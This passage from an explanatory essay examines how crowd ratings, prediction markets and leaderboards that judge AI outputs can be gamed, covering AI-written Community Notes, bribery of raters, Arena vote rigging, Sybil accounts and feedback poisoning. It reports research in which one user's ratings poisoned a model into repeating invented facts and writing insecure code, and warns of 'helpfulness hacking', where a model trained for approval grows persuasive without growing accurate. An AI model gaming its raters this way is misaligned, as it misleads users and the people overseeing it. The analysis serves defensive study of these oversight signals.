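The effect across the whole platform is less clear. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared engagement before and after the program expanded worldwide. Engagement with misleading posts fell, but engagement with fact-checked posts that were not misleading fell in parallel, so the notes probably weren't the cause. The delay before notes appear could reconcile these results. If a note appears after a post has reached 80% of its audience and cuts the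 remaining spread by 46%, it reduces the total by only about 9%. Most misleading posts with a proposed note don't get that reduction, because no note on them is published.

*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that notes on contentious political issues rarely reach a consensus, which can suppress a correction even when the facts are clear. If the right rejects every note about a false claim popular on the right, the notes look like note A to the algorithm, which cannot detect that one side is mistaken.

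Some notes also disappear after publication. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that some notes would have looked more helpful if raters with differing views hadn't reduced the consensus behind them. These raters may be removing weak notes that only one side had seen at first, or they may be determined opponents removing sound ones. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which is happening.

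### Language models join the note writers

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers connect language models that propose notes. The models work from lists of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking something like "is this true?" in a reply. A new AI writer has to submit 50 notes that pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording before raters see any of its notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its record. A writer with a net success rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

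X owns the largest AI writer. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X runs all six accounts that dominate AI note writing. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe how X's writer works. It predicts which posts are likely to earn a published note, has two models research and draft notes, and uses other models to reject weak drafts.

After submitting a note, the system checks for new human ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. Community Notes therefore already provides a live oversight signal for AI-written notes, because people's judgments determine whether a note is shown to the public or deleted.

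During four weeks in June 2026, X's writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. The daily number of published notes from all writers was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before the program admitted AI. On posts that also had notes from other writers, X's writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

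These figures show that a model can write many notes that human raters approve, but they don't show that it writes better notes than people. The system avoids posts where it predicts its note would fail, while people can write about anything. On 42% of posts with a published note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note, found it helpful and saw no need to write another. But some of those posts may never have attracted a human writer, and some volunteers may have stopped writing because AI notes usually arrived first.

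### A field test on the same posts

Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

Timing explains at least part of this gap. The AI could write a note on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference.

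The AI's advantage varied with raters' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters were more likely to say the AI notes had good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. They were also more likely to say an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

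This experiment and the study by Miller and colleagues both measured how raters judged AI notes, but neither checked whether the notes were accurate. This matters because Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that a model trained for approval can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

In February 2026, X also launched Collaborative Notes, in which an AI model drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 19,146 versions and 211,850 pieces of feedback. The final version of a note was on average more helpful than the first, and suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were among those linked to the largest improvements. The model adopted 38% of suggestions that criticized a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment.

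Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Collaborative notes attracted a median of only five raters, and only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. They also covered different posts, three-quarters of which had no other proposed note and may have been harder or less popular subjects. Developers who revise a rated output could lose raters in the same way, and ratings of the old version may no longer apply.

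### Training a writer on the crowd's verdicts

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), which uses the ratings to train the models that write notes. A reward model would predict how several kinds of users would rate a draft. The developer would calculate the quality term from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward.

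In the earlier example, note A would get a reward of 0.30 before penalties if the reward model predicted ratings of 1 from the left and 0 from the right. Note B would get 0.50 if the model predicted 0.7 from both sides. Standard RLHF would reward note A more if most of its raters came from the left, so the proposal removes one source of bias, the political makeup of the rating pool.

Biases that both sides share would remain. If people on the left and right alike prefer a confident tone, confident notes get a higher quality term, and training would make the notes more confident. Li and colleagues call the danger "helpfulness hacking" and warn that a model could learn to assemble impressive evidence for almost any claim. They also expect a model rewarded only for this score to settle on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest adding a reward for new approaches and having other models argue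 for and against each note to help raters find errors.

X has adopted part of the idea. Its own note writer uses two models to draft notes, one of which received extra training based on what people had previously found helpful. Another model learned to predict whether a note would be published. Miller and colleagues don't call the extra training RLCF or say whether it used reinforcement learning. They also don't report that model's results separately from the rest of the system's, so the benefit of the training is unknown.

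The name RLCF is also used more loosely. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies it to training on preferences inferred from citation counts. Citations reflect a community's judgment, but this version has no term for viewpoint, so a paper popular with one large group could outrank one that several groups value.

Li and colleagues mainly discuss notes on social media. They see a future problem in personal AI assistants that tailor answers to each person's beliefs, and they imagine a shared layer of notes that could appear beside any web page. The present system would be difficult to apply directly to chatbots because a note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear. Many readers can rate a note on a popular post over several days, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader.

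Reusing verdicts would be more practical. Li and colleagues suggest matching notes that people have already approved to new posts that make the same claim. A developer could do the same with common chatbot errors. Once raters had approved a note about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a program could attach it within seconds to any answer that recommended the combination. The program would have to recognize when the note applied, and patients who received the advice before the note was approved would get no warning.

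### An error that neither side can see

The quality term measures the support a note receives beyond what raters' leniency and viewpoints explain. That support can come from accuracy, but also from good sources, polite wording or a mistake that both sides share. The formula is useful against partisan voting because politics is the main division it detects and discounts. It doesn't correct for gaps in raters' knowledge of drug interactions, for example, because those gaps don't follow political lines.

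Suppose 100 people, half from each side, judge the chatbot's advice about the sore knee directly, and 80% of each half approve because they don't know about warfarin. With the same baseline and penalties as before, the dangerous answer scores 0.55, well above the threshold and higher than note B's 0.46. The answer also has a viewpoint of zero, so the algorithm would treat its approval as strong agreement across the political divide.

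Discounting a different division among raters could make matters worse. If raters split mainly by profession, with 20 pharmacists on one side and 80 laypeople on the other, the formula would treat expertise as a viewpoint. A warning that all the pharmacists found helpful and all the laypeople rejected would score about 0.26 and stay hidden. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) instead proposes estimating how strongly each rater responds to a note's quality, and reports that this sensitivity is a real and stable trait. But the model still infers quality from ratings, so it may not identify the pharmacists as sensitive to quality if most raters share the same misconception.

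The notes themselves, rather than the formula, give Community Notes an advantage here. Raters don't have to find the error, because one person who knows about the interaction can write a note that links to a medical source, and the others only have to judge whether the note is convincing. In the example, the warning would appear if at least 64 of the 100 raters, spread evenly across the two sides, found it helpful. If all 20 who already knew about the danger supported it, 44 of the other 80 would also have to find it helpful.

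That is much easier than noticing the problem unaided, although some raters might still decide that a warning about a common painkiller wasn't needed. The correction depends on someone informed seeing the answer. A confident note claiming that low doses of ibuprofen are safe with warfarin could also persuade the same 44 people if its source looked respectable and nobody checked it.

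## How participants and outsiders can distort the signal

A painkiller manufacturer could gain far more from a favorable verdict on the ibuprofen answer than any rater earns for judging it. Scoring rules and peer prediction make honesty the most rewarding choice only for people with no other stake in the result. People with such a stake may try to distort the price or vote, the verdict that settles the bets, the number of participants, or the data that trains the model.

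### Why an outside stake defeats honest payment

Suppose a rater thinks the answer is 80% likely to be faulty, and the developer pays by the logarithmic rule with b set at $100. The manufacturer offers the rater $1 for every percentage point they take off their report. If the rater reports r, their expected pay, apart from fixed amounts, is

100 × [0.8 ln(r) + 0.2 ln(1 − r)] + 100 × (1 − r).

This is highest when r is about 0.55. Compared with the honest report, reporting that value costs the rater $13.5 in expected score but earns $24.7 from the manufacturer.

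Smaller bribes also work, but they shift the report less. Expected score is almost flat near the honest report, so a slight lie barely lowers it, while the manufacturer pays for every point. At ten cents a point, the rater would report 78%. Every smooth proper scoring rule has this weakness, and raising the payments for accuracy makes the lie smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

Rare audits make bribery cheaper. If the developer audits 1% of answers and sets b at $136, the average incentive is the same as if it audited every answer with b at $1.36, so the manufacturer could buy the 55% report for about 34 cents.

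Peer prediction is just as vulnerable to bribes. In the earlier example of Miller and colleagues' method, a rater who had seen a fault expected to score 0.07 points more by flagging it than by approving the answer. If each point pays enough to cover 50 cents' worth of reading, that difference is worth $1.90, so a $2 bribe outweighs it. If the manufacturer pays more than about 23% of raters to approve everything, and the other raters know it, those who take no money will also score better by approving an answer they think is faulty, because too few of their peers will flag it. Payments based on honest audits don't give unbribed raters this incentive.

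### Betting to move a price

The usual defense of prediction markets against manipulation is that manipulators lose money to informed traders. Suppose the chance of a fault is 80% given the evidence, and someone pushes the price from 0.8 down to 0.5 in a market that uses Hanson's market maker with the liquidity parameter b set to $100. The manipulator loses $19.3 on average, and whoever moves the price back to 0.8 gains the same amount on average. Hanson and Oprea (2009) extended this argument with a model in which traders gather more information because they could win a manipulator's money, which can make prices more accurate.

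The argument assumes that traders realize someone may be manipulating the price and don't mistake the manipulator's bets for knowledge. At least one trader must also be able to learn the truth for less than the profit from correcting the price, which would be only 19 cents with b at $1. That trader must have the money to make the correction, and the correction must come before anyone acts on the price.

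Early experiments were encouraging, as Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) recount in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on racehorses and canceled them before the race. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders in a laboratory market a reason to push prices up, but the other traders allowed for this, and prices stayed as accurate as before. Rhode and Strumpf made 15 bets on two related Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US presidential race, and prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

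Rasooly and Rozzi then ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where users mostly bet a currency they could give to charity but not cash in. They chose 817 yes-or-no markets and, at random, pushed each one's price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five, or left it alone. Each push cost at most about $2.

| Time since the bets | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down (percentage points) |
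|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| One week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Markets with more traders recovered faster. Those with at least the median number reversed 33% of the push in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, reversed 47%, compared with 23% for other markets, although this difference was only marginally significant. In a follow-up on 110 markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars, the researchers pushed prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices moved part of the way back, but a gap remained on each of the six days for which the researchers had full data.

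Camerer's result differed partly because he withdrew his money. Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in, so other traders had to spend money to undo the price change. Traders may also have treated the new price as evidence, which would make part of the change permanent. Rhode and Strumpf's 15 bets were too few to detect a modest effect lasting weeks. Results could differ on large exchanges, where Rasooly and Rozzi suspect manipulation might last longer because reversing it would cost more.

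The Manifold markets had 27 traders on average when the experiment began and reversed only a quarter of the push in a week. A market on one chatbot answer would probably have fewer traders and much less time, so informed traders are unlikely to protect it much.

### Rigged votes on a public leaderboard

Most research on vote manipulation concerns Chatbot Arena, a website later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores calculated from these votes. RLHF uses the same kind of comparison, and Arena shares conversations with developers to help them improve unreleased models, but the votes don't decide whether a particular answer reaches a user.

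In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that keeping models anonymous offers little protection. They could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model. They then used records of past votes to simulate an attacker who voted only when that model appeared.

| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Comparisons the attacker had to request |
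|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to request so many comparisons because the chosen model seldom appears. But votes on other models also help, because the site calculates all the scores together. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attackers who used every comparison to promote their chosen model. With 20,000 comparisons, these attackers raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for attackers who voted dishonestly only when it appeared. Some models rose after only hundreds of votes.

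Even fewer votes can decide a close contest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model. Upsets like these strongly affect scores in the Bradley–Terry model. If a model is expected to beat a rival 95% of the time, each win raises its score by 0.05 units and each loss lowers it by 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins.

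Voters can also distort the ranking while voting honestly. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 votes to simulate people who choose prompts that suit a favored model. Adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which one model did well, raised that model from 33rd to 18th. Adding copies of a rival that the favored model usually beat raised some models by up to 15 places, and the two methods together raised one by 45. A payment rule that makes every vote honest would not prevent this, because the bias comes from the choice of prompts. A developer should therefore randomly select the answers that people judge instead of letting raters bring their own.

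Larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate, but Fleisig and colleagues found that the effort required grows only in rough proportion to the number of votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes. All these attacks were simulated, and the site's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempts.

### Entering many versions and showing the best

Developers can also influence a ranking without casting a vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena let some developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Some of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own models in Arena.

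Part of the advantage is luck, because if a developer tests 27 equally good versions, random variation in the votes will make some look better than others, and the highest score will overstate that version's quality. Arena replied that any developer could test multiple versions, and that the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes arrive. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first responses had not addressed the central issue, that developers could hide their weaker results.

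A difference of 11 points can still matter near the top of the ranking. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points on Arena's scale, or about three points per place on average, so 11 points would be worth nearly four places.

The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private testing and lets developers withdraw versions. But if a developer releases a model after testing it privately, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of designing a version to please voters. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that an experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place,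 but users then found that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Developers who want an early listing must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy for developers entering several copies of the same model in the hope that one scores well by chance. Each developer would rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradicted that ranking, all the models involved would receive the lowest of their scores, so one lucky copy would gain nothing. The researchers prove that any remaining advantage from extra copies is at most proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes on each pair of models, so quadrupling the votes halves the limit.

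### Corrupting the verdict

Traders who can't move a price may try to change the verdict that settles the bets. Kalshi's staff decide how its markets resolve, while Polymarket relies on people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that owners put up their tokens and vote on disputed outcomes, and the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners. This is a form of output agreement, so a voter does best by joining whichever side they expect to win. That is usually the side telling the truth, because the truth is the easiest thing for strangers to agree on. Owners also want people to trust the system, since their tokens would otherwise lose value.

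The arrangement failed in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Traders who had bet on "yes" pressed for a vote when Polymarket's staff were away and few token owners were taking part. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the vote, and "yes" won with 99% of the vote.

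Astral Codex Ten considers this the only real breakdown among the disputes it examined. Most of the others came from ambiguous rules. In one, traders had bet more than $100 million on a question that depended on whether a jacket worn by Ukraine's president counted as a suit. Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month, so a few scandals are weak evidence of how often verdicts are wrong. An AI developer might see more disputes, because a "faulty" output can be harder to define than a suit.

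People can also target the evidence behind a verdict. One Polymarket question depended on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. A few hours before the market closed, the map falsely showed that Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Polymarket paid the traders who had bet on a capture. The institute later called the edit unapproved and fired a staff member.

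In March 2026, bettors threatened Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, over his report that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside Jerusalem on March 10. Traders had staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about Iranian strikes. Its rules excluded intercepted missiles, so the payout depended on whether the missile had hit the ground. According to Fabian's account in The Times of Israel, which Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* quotes at length, one person warned him that if he made bettors lose $900,000, they would spend at least that much to "finish" him. Another bettor offered to share winnings with a fellow journalist who could persuade Fabian to change the report.

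Fabian checked his facts again, kept the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the accounts involved. But Fabian told The Atlantic that he had briefly wondered whether he was wrong, and that he still thinks about bettors when he reports.

A pharmacist whose audits settle bets would be in a similar position. The developer could keep the pharmacist's name secret, wait until betting closes to choose which answers to audit, and limit the size of the bets. Smaller bets reduce what traders can gain by corrupting an audit, but not what the painkiller manufacturer can gain.

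### One person with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. In a simple vote, an actor with a hundred accounts has a hundred times the influence of an actor with one. But extra accounts give no extra power over the price in Hanson's market maker, because the cost of moving the price depends only on the total number of shares sold. A hundred accounts that buy one share each pay the same in total as one account that buys a hundred.

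Rules that protect an informed minority are especially vulnerable to fake accounts. The quorum rule described earlier holds back an answer if 12 of 101 raters object. About five honest raters object to a typical sound answer, so an attacker who controlled eight of the 101 accounts could usually block it. Under majority rule, the attacker would need about 48. The developer can't easily let a few pharmacists overrule the crowd without giving a few fake accounts the same power.

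Fake accounts can also collect peer prediction payments by agreeing with each other. If they all flag by length, as in the earlier example of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each averages 0.5 points when matched with another fake account and zero when matched with an honest rater. An attacker who controls more than about 13% of the accounts would therefore earn more this way than by having them all rate honestly.

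### Poisoned feedback

Distorted ratings do lasting harm if a developer trains on them. An attacker needs a large share of the feedback on only one subject, not of all the feedback. If one of the roughly 1,000 hearts in the trial at Meta went to an answer about blood thinners, a user who gave ten hearts to bad advice on that subject would outvote everyone else.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user could change a model's responses to other users with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After training on this feedback, the model was more likely to repeat invented facts and write insecure code. Whether this would work in practice depends on how a developer filters feedback and how much weight it gives any one person.

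An attacker can also be a paid rater who wants the model to reflect their own preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening et al., 2025) proves that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that even one rater who misreports strategically can pull the model arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group.

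They proved that in the worst case, any strategyproof method does k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, such a method might achieve only a tenth of the possible benefit to the group. Letting one randomly chosen rater decide everything would do about as well in that worst case. That method is also strategyproof, because the chosen rater has no reason to lie and nobody else has any influence. The theorem concerns how well a model satisfies raters' preferences, so it doesn't show how many more factual errors a strategyproof model would make.

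Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and uses medians instead of averages. Suppose five raters score an answer 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. If the last rater reports 100 instead, the average rises from 7.4 to 25.6, but the median stays at 7. Under certain conditions on the training data, the model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

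A few extreme raters have little effect on a median, whether they are dishonest or unusually well informed. If eight of ten raters like the ibuprofen answer, the median will be favorable however low the two who know about warfarin rate it. The method is therefore better suited to settling differences of taste than to finding rare faults.

### What the defenses cost an attacker

Identity checks make each fake account more expensive, but they don't stop real people from taking bribes. Huang and colleagues estimated that without any defenses, an attack on Arena would cost about $440, mostly for learning to recognize the chosen model. Arena already had bot detection and limits on voting speed, and it worked with the researchers to add logins and more bot tests. If each account could make only 100 requests, the 206,000 comparisons needed to move a model from fifth to first would require 2,060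 accounts. Requiring a new prompt each time would add about $2.20 per request by the researchers' estimate, or roughly $450,000 in total. That figure may be too high, because Min and colleagues could still recognize models on prompts they hadn't prepared for.

Software for detecting suspicious voting has had mixed results. Huang and colleagues could detect careless attackers, but not those who imitated ordinary voters on comparisons irrelevant to their attack. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores exposed the imitators but made the leaderboard less useful. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that were unlikely given past results, their best attacks still raised a model by six or seven places. The same filter would be dangerous for judging chatbot answers, because it would also discard the rare objection to ibuprofen.

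Raters who put down a deposit lose it if an audit contradicts them. To outweigh a $2 bribe when the developer audits 1% of answers, the deposit has to be at least $200, even if audits catch every lie. A rater who makes honest mistakes on one answer in five would then lose an average of 40 cents per answer, most of the 50 cents they might earn for reading it.

Reputation is less of a burden on honest raters, since they build it by doing their job, and it limits the influence of new accounts. But an attacker can earn a good record on easy answers and then use it to influence the rating of the one that matters. Under the weights described earlier, a rater with a 90% record counts for more than five raters with 60% records, so the raters with the best records are the most valuable to bribe.

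Random assignment keeps attackers from concentrating their votes on one answer. Suppose the manufacturer controls 100 of 1,000 raters, and the developer picks ten at random for each answer. The chance that at least six of the ten belong to the manufacturer is about one in 7,000. If anyone could rate any answer, all 100 could vote on the same one. But random assignment doesn't help when most honest raters already approve of a dangerous answer.

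Audits can catch that answer if the auditor is competent and honest. The developer could have a second pharmacist recheck a random tenth of the audits without telling the first, which would raise the average cost of an audit from $30 to $33. If the first pharmacist gave 20 false verdicts, there would then be an 88% chance that at least one was rechecked.
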